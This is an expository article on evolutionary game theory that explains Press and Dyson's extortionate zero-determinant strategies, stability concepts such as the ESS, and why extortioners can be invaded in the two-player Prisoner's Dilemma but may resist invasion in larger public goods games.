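# Evolutionary stability of extortion strategies in public goods games and the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma

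## The two games, the standard strategies and the tests of stability

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how rules of behaviour spread or die out in a population when players with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found an unexpected kind of strategy, called extortionate, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the field's oldest models. A player who uses it never earns less than the opponent, and takes the larger share of whatever the two gain above the payoff for mutual defection. Similar strategies exist for larger groups playing a public goods game, in which people contribute to a common pool and share what it yields.

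Extortioners who beat each opponent may still not persist, because once they are common they mostly meet one another. In pairs, more cooperative players can always invade a population of extortioners, but in groups of three or more, sufficiently harsh extortioners can resist any single rare mutant. Explaining this difference requires putting both games in the same units and specifying what "stable" means, since the word has at least four definitions in this literature.

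### Two games with one set of payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators would.

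Repetition lets each player respond to the other's past moves. The model used here has no last round, because cooperation would collapse if the players knew which round was last. Both would defect in that round whatever had happened before, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists use the average payoff per round, because totals over infinitely many rounds are awkward to compare. A loss that a player suffers only a few times therefore has no effect on the average.

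The public goods game extends the problem to n players, each of whom decides in every round whether to contribute an amount c. Total contributions grow by a factor r, with r between 1 and n, and all n players receive equal shares whether they contributed or not. If j of a player's n − 1 co-players contribute, the payoffs in Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, are:

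- for a contributor, rc(j + 1)/n − c
- for a defector, rcj/n

Since r is greater than 1, each player earns more when everyone contributes (rc − c) than when nobody does (zero). Since r is less than n, a contributor gets back only rc/n of the c paid in, a loss of c(1 − r/n) however many others contribute. In *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, Peña and Nöldeke (2023) separate this private loss from the total gain to the other players, which here is (n − 1)rc/n. They call a game an n-player prisoners' dilemma when cooperating helps the others but defecting is the better choice whatever the others do. The linear public goods game fits this description for every n.

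With n = 2, the public goods game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Putting j = 1 and j = 0 into the formulas gives T = rc/2, R = rc − c, P = 0 and S = rc/2 − c, and the order T > R > P > S holds when 1 < r < 2. For r = 1.6 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 0.8, 0.6, 0 and −0.2. The table compares them with the payoffs in a group of three with the same r and c.

| Co-players who contribute | Contributor in a pair | Defector in a pair | Contributor in a group of three | Defector in a group of three |
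|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |

Full contribution gives each player a payoff of 0.6 in both cases, but the private loss from contributing rises from 0.2 to 0.47 because the share of a contribution that returns to its giver falls from r/2 to r/3. Pairs and larger groups compared at a fixed r therefore differ in both the number of players and the strength of the temptation to defect.

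The two-player public goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but many Prisoner's Dilemmas are not public goods games. Every two-player public goods game satisfies T + S = R + P, so defecting gains the same amount (0.2 here) against a cooperator as against a defector. With the values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A result proved with the public goods formulas at n = 2 therefore covers only Prisoner's Dilemmas that satisfy T + S = R + P, and needs a further argument to cover the rest.

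All members of a group receive the same share of the pool, so in any round a defector earns c more than a contributor in the same group. Over a long game, the difference between two players' average payoffs is c times the difference between their contribution rates.

### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for a repeated game may depend on the whole history of play. A memory-one strategy depends only on the last round, so it can be written as a list of probabilities of cooperating in the next round. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, first list the cases in which the player has just cooperated, from all co-players cooperating down to none, and then the cases in which the player has just defected, in the same order. The list has four numbers in a two-player game and six in a three-player game. It leaves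 out the first move, whose influence usually fades in an infinitely repeated game.

| Strategy | In a pair | In a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | (1, 1; 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect (ALLD) | (0, 0; 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-Tat, in groups proportional Tit-for-Tat (pTFT) | (1, 0; 1, 0) | (1, ½, 0; 1, ½, 0) |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1) |

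Tit-for-Tat copies the opponent's last move. How to extend it to groups is less obvious. Earlier work mostly used threshold rules, under which a player cooperates if at least a fixed number of co-players did so in the last round. A pTFT player instead cooperates with probability j/(n − 1), where j is the number of its n − 1 co-players who just cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this is the more natural extension because, as with Tit-for-Tat but not threshold rules, the user's payoff always equals the co-players' average. The payoffs are equal because a pTFT player contributes as often as its co-players do on average, and the payoff gap depends only on how often each player contributes. This makes pTFT one of the zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a linear relation between the user's payoff and the co-players' average. Extortionate strategies belong to the same class.

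In the two-player game, a WSLS player repeats the last move after receiving T or R and changes it after receiving P or S. The player therefore cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. In the group version, players likewise cooperate only after a unanimous round. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) describes how such a group recovers when one member defects by mistake. Everyone defects in the next round because the moves were mixed, and then cooperates again because the defection was unanimous.

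Tit-for-Tat players recover from mistakes much less well. One mistake starts a long series of alternating defections, and two players who occasionally make mistakes average (T + R + P + S)/4 per round over a long game. With the payoffs above, this average is 0.3, half the payoff from steady cooperation.

If all members of a group use memory-one strategies, their long-run payoffs can be calculated from those strategies. A round among n players has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, four for a pair and eight for a group of three, and the strategies determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other. Each player's average payoff then depends on the share of rounds that the group spends in each outcome. For example, a WSLS player paired with an ALLD player cooperates after mutual defection and receives S, then switches back to defection and receives P. This cycle repeats, so the WSLS player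 averages −0.1 and the ALLD player 0.4.

### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and drift

Suppose nearly everyone in a large population uses one strategy, X (the resident), and a few players use another, Y (the mutant). Players meet at random in pairs or groups and play the repeated game, and the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads.

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no lone deviator among players who use it can earn more than they do. Whether WSLS meets this condition depends on group size. An ALLD player in a group of WSLS players exploits them every second round and gets nothing in between, for an average of rc(n − 1)/(2n). The residents earn rc − c in groups of their own. The defector therefore earns no more than the residents if r ≥ 2n/(n + 1), the condition Hilbe and colleagues state for WSLS to be a Nash equilibrium. With r = 1.6 and c = 1, the residents earn 0.6,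 while the defector averages 0.4 in a pair and 0.53 in a group of three. The defector also earns 0.6 in a group of four, and in a group of five it earns 0.64 and invades.

The group of four shows what a Nash equilibrium leaves open. A mutant that ties with the residents does not violate the definition, yet selection has no grip on it while it is rare. The evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, closes this gap with a second requirement. Write E(X, Y) for the average payoff of an X player against a Y player. In the version given by Broom and Rychtář (2016), in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games*, X is an ESS in a two-player game if, for every other strategy Y, one of the following holds:

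- E(X, X) > E(Y, X)
- E(X, X) = E(Y, X) and E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y)

Both lines come from comparing what residents and mutants earn. If mutants make up a small fraction ε of the population, residents earn (1 − ε)E(X, X) + εE(X, Y) and mutants earn (1 − ε)E(Y, X) + εE(Y, Y). Because nearly all encounters are with residents, the 1 − ε terms determine which type earns more, unless E(X, X) = E(Y, X), in which case the ε terms determine it.

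ALLD shows how much this second line can matter. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the only ESS, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns −0.2 while they earn zero. In the infinitely repeated game, a Tit-for-Tat mutant loses to a defector once and then defects too. That one loss has no effect on the long-run average, so E(ALLD, ALLD) and E(TFT, ALLD) are both zero. Two Tit-for-Tat players who start by cooperating earn 0.6 from each other, while a defector still earns zero against Tit-for-Tat, so ALLD fails the second line. The tie depends on the game being infinite. In a game of finite expected length, the opening loss would lower the mutant's average, and very rare Tit-for-Tat players would do slightly worse than the defectors around them.

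If mutants tie with residents on both lines, the two do equally well in every kind of encounter, and chance alone determines whether the mutants become more or less common, a process called neutral drift. In a population of 100 players, a single neutral mutant has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing everyone else, because each player is equally likely to be the one whose strategy spreads to the whole population.

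Neutral drift can open a cooperative population to defectors. ALLC players who appear among Tit-for-Tat players are neutral, since everybody cooperates and earns 0.6. A defector who arrives later earns 0.8 from each ALLC player and nothing, on average, from each Tit-for-Tat player. If ALLC has drifted above three quarters of the population, the defector's average exceeds 0.6 and selection favours defection. Hilbe and colleagues describe the same process in groups, where unconditional cooperators enter a population of conditional cooperators by drift and defectors then invade.

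### The ESS condition for groups

In a group of n players a mutant may have anywhere from zero to n − 1 other mutants for company, so there are more payoffs to compare. Write E(X; i) for the payoff of a resident with i mutants among the co-players, and E(Y; i) for the payoff of a mutant with i other mutants among the co-players. The condition in Broom and Rychtář is a chain of tie-breaks:

1. Compare E(X; 0) with E(Y; 0), which pits a resident among residents against the only mutant in a group.
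2. If these are equal, compare E(X; 1) with E(Y; 1), where the mutant's group now contains two mutants.
3. Continue, adding one mutant at a time, until the payoffs differ or i reaches n − 1.

X is stable against Y if the first difference favours X. If every step is a tie, the outcome depends on drift. With n = 2, the list has two steps and is the same as the two-player condition. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. In a randomly formed group, the chance that i particular co-players are all mutants is εⁱ, so when mutants are rare, each step carries far less weight than the one before it and matters only if all earlier steps are ties.

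Testing ALLD residents against pTFT mutants in a group of three requires every comparison on the list. A lone pTFT player soon defects along with its two co-players, so everyone averages zero and the first comparison is a tie. The second is also a tie, because two pTFT players grouped with one defector each contribute with probability at most one half, and only if the other has just contributed, so contributions die out. In a group of three pTFT players who begin by contributing, contributions continue and each player earns 0.6, while a defector with two pTFT co-players still averages zero. ALLD therefore loses at the third comparison, whereas in a pair it loses at the second.

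The extra step makes a large practical difference. If mutants make up one percent of the population, a mutant in a pair meets another mutant in one game out of a hundred, and its average advantage over the residents is 0.006. In a group of three, both co-players are mutants in one game out of ten thousand, and the advantage shrinks to 0.00006. A single mutant has no advantage, which is why Hilbe and colleagues say that pTFT enters a population of defectors by neutral drift, whatever the group size. Selection can favour the mutants only after a few have become established by chance. Hilbe and colleagues use "neutral" to describe the payoff of a single mutant, not the payoffs when several mutants share a group.

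### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

Axelrod argued in the early 1980s that strategies leading to reciprocal cooperation are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, replied that no pure strategy can be. A pure strategy prescribes a definite move after every history. ALLC, ALLD, Tit-for-Tat and WSLS are pure, but pTFT in a group of three is not, because it sometimes cooperates with probability one half.

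The simplest argument for a result of this kind uses mimics. When two players use the same pure strategy X, only one course of play can occur. There is always a mimic, a different strategy Y that makes the same moves along that course and departs from X only after a history that never occurs. Y then plays exactly as X does against both X and Y, so all four payoffs in the ESS condition are equal and its strict inequality fails. ALLC is a mimic among Tit-for-Tat players, since the two strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection and nobody defects.

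A mimic gains an advantage over the resident strategy only when a third strategy triggers the behaviour in which the two differ. Suppose a Tit-for-Tat population contains a few Tit-for-Two-Tats players, who defect only after two defections in a row, and a few suspicious Tit-for-Tat players, who open with a defection and then copy their opponent. Ordinary and suspicious Tit-for-Tat players fall into alternating defections, and each averages (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3 per round. A Tit-for-Two-Tats player ignores the opening defection, so it and the suspicious player cooperate from the second round on and earn 0.6 each per round. Tit-for-Tat and Tit-for-Two-Tats do equally well against everyone else. With both newcomers present, Tit-for-Two-Tats therefore earns strictly more than the resident strategy, although neither newcomer could have beaten the residents by itself.

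Axelrod and his critics did not in fact contradict each other, because they meant different things by stability. Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, sets four definitions side by side. All four require that no mutant earn more against the residents than the residents earn among themselves, and they part ways over ties:

| Definition | What a tie requires of the resident |
|---|---|
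| Axelrod's "collective stability" | Nothing more, so this is a Nash equilibrium |
| Maynard Smith's ESS | To do strictly better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | To do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy |
| Bendor and Swistak | To do at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself |

No strategy in the evolutionary version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the second or third definition. Many satisfy the fourth, which was proposed by the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak and allows for mimics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include strategies that support any level of cooperation from none to complete, provided the game is likely enough to continue. We can therefore infer little about how cooperative a population will be from the fact that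 a strategy meets this weaker standard.

The impossibility result also rests on two assumptions that modellers often drop. The first is that every conceivable strategy can appear as a mutant. If players can only cooperate always or defect always, no mimic of ALLD exists and ALLD is an ESS. The second is that nobody makes mistakes. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of erring and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors make every sequence occur sooner or later, which exposes any differences between a mimic and the strategy it copies. A WSLS player who defects by accident against an ALLC player earns T and goes on defecting, since the opponent never retaliates. Pinheiro and colleagues found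 that this prevents unconditional cooperators from drifting into a WSLS population.

"Unstable" can therefore describe two different situations. A mutant may earn strictly more than the residents from the start, so that selection favors it. Or it may only tie with them, and then its spread depends on luck, on meeting others of its kind, or on the arrival of a third strategy. Extortioners can always be tied, because they never cooperate after mutual defection. Among themselves they settle into defection and earn zero, and an ALLD player who joins them also earns zero. Every pure strategy in the error-free game has the same weakness, so it cannot explain the difference between pairs and larger groups. Explaining that difference requires looking for mutants that earn more than zero among extortioners.

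## What makes a strategy extortionate, for a pair and for a group

To find mutants that earn more than zero among extortioners, we need to know exactly how extortioners play. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson showed that a simple strategy can let one player of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma insist on an unfair share of the gains, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible. Their strategies fix a straight-line relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does.

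### What Press and Dyson found

Press and Dyson considered two memory-one players, whose strategies together determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run. They wrote any weighted sum of the two average payoffs, plus a constant, as a ratio of two determinants. A determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, and it is zero whenever two columns of the table are identical. In the numerator's table, one column depends only on the first player's strategy, and another contains the weighted sum of payoffs, plus the constant, for each outcome. If the first player chooses probabilities that make these columns identical, the numerator is zero, and so is the weighted sum of average payoffs plus the constant. Press and Dyson therefore called such strategies zero-determinant, or ZD.

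A player can use this method to hold the opponent's average payoff at any chosen value between P and R, but cannot fix their own payoff in the same way. The only strategy that satisfies the equations for fixing one's own payoff is to repeat one's own last move forever, which gives no control.

Extortion uses different weights. With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), Press and Dyson's example is a player who cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent does best by always cooperating, and then earns 1.91 while the extortioner earns 3.73. The extortioner therefore gets 2.73 more than the mutual-defection payoff of 1, and the opponent gets 0.91 more. The ratio of these surpluses, here 3, is the extortion factor χ. As χ increases, the most the extortioner can earn rises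 towards 4.33, but the opponent's best payoff falls towards 1, which the opponent could also get by defecting.

Press and Dyson also simulated opponents who repeatedly made small changes to their strategies that raised their own payoffs. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, all of these opponents ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 while the extortioner earned 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. They expected an opponent who understood the extortion to behave differently. Such an opponent faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both worse off. The opponent might refuse in the hope of a better offer.

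A longer memory does not help the opponent escape extortion. For any strategy that uses more of the history, Press and Dyson constructed a memory-one strategy that would leave each player's average payoff unchanged against the same memory-one player.

### Akin's lemma and the enforced relation

A shorter argument gives the same relation without determinants and works for groups of any size. It relies on a result that Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used to study cooperative strategies. Later writers call it Akin's lemma, although Akin credits the result and its proof to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

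Suppose a player uses a memory-one strategy and contributes in round m with probability q(m). After each round, let a be the player's last move, 1 for contributing and 0 for defecting, and let p be the player's probability of contributing in the next round.

1. Averaged over everything that could happen in round m, p equals q(m + 1) and a equals q(m). The average of p − a in that round is therefore q(m + 1) − q(m).
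2. When we add these differences over the first M rounds, all the terms in the middle cancel. What remains is q(M + 1) − q(1), which lies between −1 and 1.
3. Dividing by M gives the average of p − a per round, which approaches zero as M grows.

A player's probability of contributing cannot keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game, switches from contributing to defecting must balance switches back. The argument does not depend on the co-players' strategies, so it holds however much they remember and even if they coordinate with one another.

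The lemma applies to every memory-one strategy, but it does not always impose a linear relation between the players' payoffs. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) lists what it implies for deterministic strategies in the two-player game. A Tit-for-Tat player must cooperate alone exactly as often as they defect alone, which makes the two players' payoffs equal. A WSLS player must cooperate alone as often as both players defect, which does not impose a linear relation. With r = 1.6 and c = 1, a WSLS player and their partner earn −0.1 and 0.4 if the partner is ALLD, 0.6 each if the partner is also WSLS, and 0.8 and −0.2 if the partner is ALLC and the WSLS player has defected once by accident. These three pairs of payoffs do not lie on a straight line.

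To enforce a line, a player has to choose p so that p − a is itself a weighted sum of payoffs. In their 2014 work on groups, Hilbe and colleagues set, for every possible outcome of a round,

p − a = φ × [s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l − co-players' average payoff]

where φ is a positive number. The left side averages zero over a long game, so the bracket must average zero too. This gives the enforced relation:

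**co-players' average = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l**

The first two terms in the bracket set a target for the co-players' payoff, based on what the player earned. If the co-players earned more than this target in the last round, the player becomes less likely to contribute than their own last move alone would make them. If the co-players earned less, the player becomes more likely to contribute.

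The slope s is how much the co-players' average payoff rises when the player's own payoff rises by one unit. The baseline l is what each player earns if everyone uses the same ZD strategy, because their payoffs are then equal, and equal payoffs satisfy the relation only at l. The convergence factor φ, which does not appear in the relation, controls how strongly the player reacts to each round and therefore how quickly the average payoffs come to satisfy the relation. After M rounds, the two sides of the relation can differ by at most 1/(φM).

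Hilbe and colleagues proved in 2015 that a memory-one strategy in the public goods game is ZD exactly when each additional contributor among the co-players changes the player's probability of contributing by the same amount, and the player's own contribution in the previous round adds a constant to that probability. WSLS does not meet these conditions for any group size. A ZD strategy has three parameters (l, s and φ), while a memory-one strategy in a group of four has eight, so most memory-one strategies are not ZD.

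### Extortionate, fair, generous and equalizer strategies

Payoffs can be plotted with a player's own average on the horizontal axis and the co-players' average on the vertical axis. The player earns the same as the co-players on the diagonal, more below it and less above it. In a pair with r = 1.6 and c = 1, all possible results lie in a parallelogram with corners at mutual defection (0, 0), mutual cooperation (0.6, 0.6), and the two one-sided outcomes (0.8, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8). A ZD player confines the results to a straight line, and the co-players' behaviour determines where on that line they fall.

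- **Extortionate:** The line leaves the diagonal at mutual defection and rises less steeply than the diagonal (l = 0 and s between 0 and 1). The player never earns less than the co-players' average.
- **Fair:** The line is the diagonal itself (s = 1), and l has no effect. Tit-for-Tat and pTFT are fair.
- **Generous:** The line meets the diagonal at mutual cooperation (l = rc − c and s between 0 and 1). Everywhere else it lies above the diagonal, so the player bears the larger part of any shortfall from full cooperation.
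- **Equalizer:** The line is horizontal (s = 0), so the co-players' average is l whatever they do.

Equalizers were not entirely new in 2012, since Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had described them for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1997. The table gives one strategy of each kind for a pair, with φ = 1. It lists the probabilities of cooperating in the same order as before, starting with the two cases in which the player has just cooperated. The last two columns show the player's payoff, then the partner's.

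| Kind | l | s | Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0 | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.1; 0.6, 0) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 0 |
| Fair (Tit-for-Tat) | any | 1 | (1, 0; 1, 0) | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0 |
| Generous | 0.6 | 0.5 | (1, 0.4; 0.9, 0.3) | 0.60, 0.60 | −0.07, 0.27 |
| Equalizer | 0.3 | 0 | (0.7, 0.5; 0.5, 0.3) | 0.68, 0.30 | −0.08, 0.30 |

The partner of an extortioner or a generous player earns more by cooperating, while the partner of an equalizer has no reason to prefer either move. Extortioners and Tit-for-Tat players both hold a persistent defector to zero, but they divide the gains differently with a partner who cooperates.

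A single player's control weakens as groups grow. Hilbe and colleagues found that one player can act as an equalizer only if n is at most 2r/(r − 1). With r = 1.6, a player can do this in a group of five but not six. Fair strategies remain available in groups of every size.

### How an extortioner plays in a pair and in a group of four

The extortioner's probabilities follow from the rule for p − a. In a pair with r = 1.6, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the target for the partner's payoff is half of the extortioner's own. The bracket then takes a different value after each of the four outcomes:

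| Last round | Extortioner earned | Target for partner | Partner earned | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.3φ |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.9φ |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6φ |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest φ that keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1 is 10/9. At this value, the extortioner cooperates with probability 2/3 if the partner has just cooperated and never cooperates if the partner has just defected, regardless of its own last move. The strategy is therefore Tit-for-Tat, except that it defects with probability 1/3 when Tit-for-Tat would reply with cooperation.

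Smaller values of φ enforce the same relation through different behaviour. At φ = 0.1, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.97 after mutual cooperation, 0.91 after cooperating alone and 0.06 after defecting alone. This player seldom switches between cooperating and defecting, so someone who watched a few rounds could easily mistake them for an unconditional cooperator or defector. After 100 rounds, the two sides of the relation may still differ by up to 0.1, compared with 0.009 for the strategy that cooperates with probability 2/3.

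*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions that all two-player extortioners meet. First, they never cooperate after mutual defection. Second, their probabilities of cooperating after the two outcomes in which the players' moves differ add up to less than one. Both versions above meet these two conditions, with sums of 2/3 and 0.97. The third condition ties the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation to the two probabilities in the sum, so even a small change to one probability can make a strategy no longer extortionate.

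In a group of four with the same r, c and s, the extortioner whose own last move makes no difference cooperates with these probabilities:

| Co-players who contributed last round | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (s = 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| pTFT | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If all three co-players always contribute, the extortioner contributes in four rounds out of seven and earns 0.86, while each co-player earns 0.43. The ratio is again two to one, but the extortioner contributes less often than in a pair, where it contributes in two rounds out of three. In the larger group, the co-players also benefit from one another's contributions, so the extortioner has to contribute less often to keep the same ratio.

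A general rule follows from the enforced relation and the payoffs of the public goods game. In the long run, an extortioner's contribution rate is a fixed fraction of the co-players' average rate, however they behave. The fraction is

k = [n − (1 − s)r(n − 1)] / [ns + (1 − s)r]

which is 2/3 in the pair and 4/7 in the group of four. For pTFT, k is 1. A generous player with the same slope is the mirror image of the extortioner and defects at the fraction k of the rate at which the co-players defect.

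### The limit on extortion in groups

In a pair, extortioners can choose any χ, however large, as Press and Dyson showed. In larger groups they often cannot. The limit comes from the probability of contributing after a round in which the extortioner defected and everyone else contributed. In that round the extortioner earned rc(n − 1)/n, and the co-players earned c less. The rule for p − a then gives the extortioner a probability of

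φ × [c − (1 − s) × rc(n − 1)/n]

which cannot be negative. The slope must therefore be at least

s = ((n − 1)r − n)/((n − 1)r)

When r exceeds n/(n − 1), the extortion factor cannot exceed (n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n). For smaller r, this expression is negative and the extortion factor has no upper limit. This is always the case for a pair in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where n/(n − 1) is 2 and r is below 2.

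The highest possible χ is the ratio of payoffs when one player never contributes and all the others always do. This is the most a player can do to get ahead. The player then earns c more than each co-player in every round, but cannot keep the co-players from sharing in the pool they build.

| Group size | Highest χ at r = 1.6 | Highest χ at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | – |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
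| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 2.11 |
| Very large | 2.67 | 2 |

In very large groups, the limit approaches r/(r − 1). This limit applies only to a player acting alone, and extortioners who coordinate can exceed it.

Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, reached the same limit by extending Press and Dyson's determinants to n players. Their χ is on a different scale because they compare the extortioner's surplus with the sum of the co-players' surpluses, while Hilbe and colleagues compare it with the average. Multiplying Pan and colleagues' χ by n − 1 converts it to the χ used here. On their scale, a fair player in a group of three has χ = 0.5, and the limit at r = 1.6 is 8 instead of 16. They also count the unit that each player can contribute as part of the payoff, so mutual defection pays 1 in their formulas and 0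 in Hilbe and colleagues', but the surpluses are the same.

Pan and colleagues concluded that a higher r protects people from extortioners, because it lowers the limit on the extortion factor. When r is close to 1, the extortion factor can be very large, but there is little to extort. In a very large group with r = 1.1, the limit is 11, but full contribution gives each player a net gain of only a tenth of what they put in.

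### Why a defector can count as an extortioner

In the public goods game, the definition of extortion awkwardly includes ALLD whenever r is above n/(n − 1). ALLD is a ZD strategy with a baseline of zero, and for these values of r its slope, ((n − 1)r − n)/((n − 1)r), lies between 0 and 1. That slope is the lowest an extortioner can have.

This does not happen in a pair. With r = 1.6, a partner who always cooperates with an ALLD player earns −0.2 and gives the defector 0.8. The partner's payoff falls as the defector's rises, with a slope of −0.25. Chen, Wang and Fu (2022), in *The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies*, found the same for all two-player games with T + S = R + P, in which unconditional strategies are ZD strategies with a negative χ. In this example, χ is −4. With Axelrod's payoffs, T + S differs from R + P, and the ZD formula does not fit ALLD exactly. Knight and colleagues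 estimated χ from actual play with those payoffs and got a best fit of −2.9 for an unconditional defector, far outside the extortionate range.

The slope changes sign in groups because the co-players can gain from one another's contributions. If all n − 1 of them contribute, each gets back r(n − 1)/n units for every unit it contributes, even though the defector adds nothing. This exceeds one unit when r > n/(n − 1). The payoffs of the co-players and the defector then rise and fall together, as they would with an extortioner.

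Unlike a defector, an extortioner responds to the co-players. As s falls towards the lower limit, the fraction k falls to zero. At the limit, a ZD player with baseline zero never resumes contributing after a defection, and after each contribution stops with the same fixed probability, whatever the others have done. This player eventually stops for good, and from then on is indistinguishable from ALLD. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) gives an example close to this limit. In a group of three with r = 1.6, the extortioner has a χ of 7.9, just under the limit of 8 on the paper's scale. The player contributes again with a probability of about 0.87 after contributing, but at most 0.01 after defecting.

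"Extortionate" therefore covers a range of behaviour, from near-perfect reciprocity when the slope s is close to 1 to permanent defection when s is at its lower limit. Knowing that a strategy is extortionate is not enough to tell whether it can resist invasion. Here "extortioner" means a player whose slope is above the lower limit, and who so responds at least a little to the co-players.

Even a responsive extortioner can defect most of the time if its opponents do not cooperate. In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 two-player strategies, a ZD extortioner with χ = 2 spent 65 percent of rounds in mutual defection, compared with 80 percent for the unconditional defector. The extortioner outscored its opponent in 85 percent of matches but ranked 200th by average score, three places above the defector.

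Among co-players who do contribute, the difference is much larger. Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of eight with r = 2 and c = 1, in which the extortioners had a slope of 0.8, or χ = 1.25. The lower limit on the slope for these groups is 0.43. If all seven co-players always contribute, an extortioner with a slope of 0.8 contributes with probability 0.8 after contributing and 0.65 after defecting, so it contributes in about 76 percent of rounds.

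| Eighth player, with seven unconditional contributors | Share of rounds contributing | Own payoff | Co-players' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| pTFT | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extortioner (s = 0.8) | 76% | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| ALLD | 0% | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Each of the seven contributors loses only 0.06 when the group includes this extortioner instead of a pTFT player, compared with 0.25 when it includes a defector. A player who was certain that the others would contribute regardless would do better to defect outright. The extortioner gives up part of that gain to raise the others' payoff from contributing.

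How much this incentive matters to an individual depends on group size. In the pair with r = 1.6 and s = 0.5, a partner who switches from always defecting to always cooperating loses 0.2 per round from the switch itself, but gains 0.53 because the extortioner responds by cooperating in two rounds out of three. In the group of eight, one co-player who starts contributing while the other six defect loses 0.75 from the switch itself and gains less than 0.03, because the extortioner responds by contributing in only about one round in nine. The seven co-players would all gain if they contributed together, but none of them gains by contributing alone.

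## Why extortioners are unstable in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma

In a pair, an extortioner has only one co-player, who can draw out some cooperation without anyone else's help. This is enough to open a large population of extortioners to invasion, however harsh they are. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, argued this within months of Press and Dyson's paper, and Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, took the analysis further. The argument has four steps:

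1. A successful strategy becomes common, and its users then mostly meet one another.
2. Two extortioners earn nothing from each other. Each enforces a surplus χ times as large as the other's, and since χ is above 1, both relations can hold only if both surpluses are zero.
3. A mutant who keeps cooperating gets some cooperation back from an extortioner. The extortioner takes the larger part of the gain, but the mutant's part is still above zero.
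4. The mutant therefore earns more than the extortioners earn from one another, and spreads, even though it earns less than every extortioner it plays.

The second step takes effect quickly. If two extortioners start by cooperating, and each then cooperates with probability 2/3 after the other has cooperated and never after the other has defected, they reach mutual defection after 4.2 rounds on average and never cooperate again.

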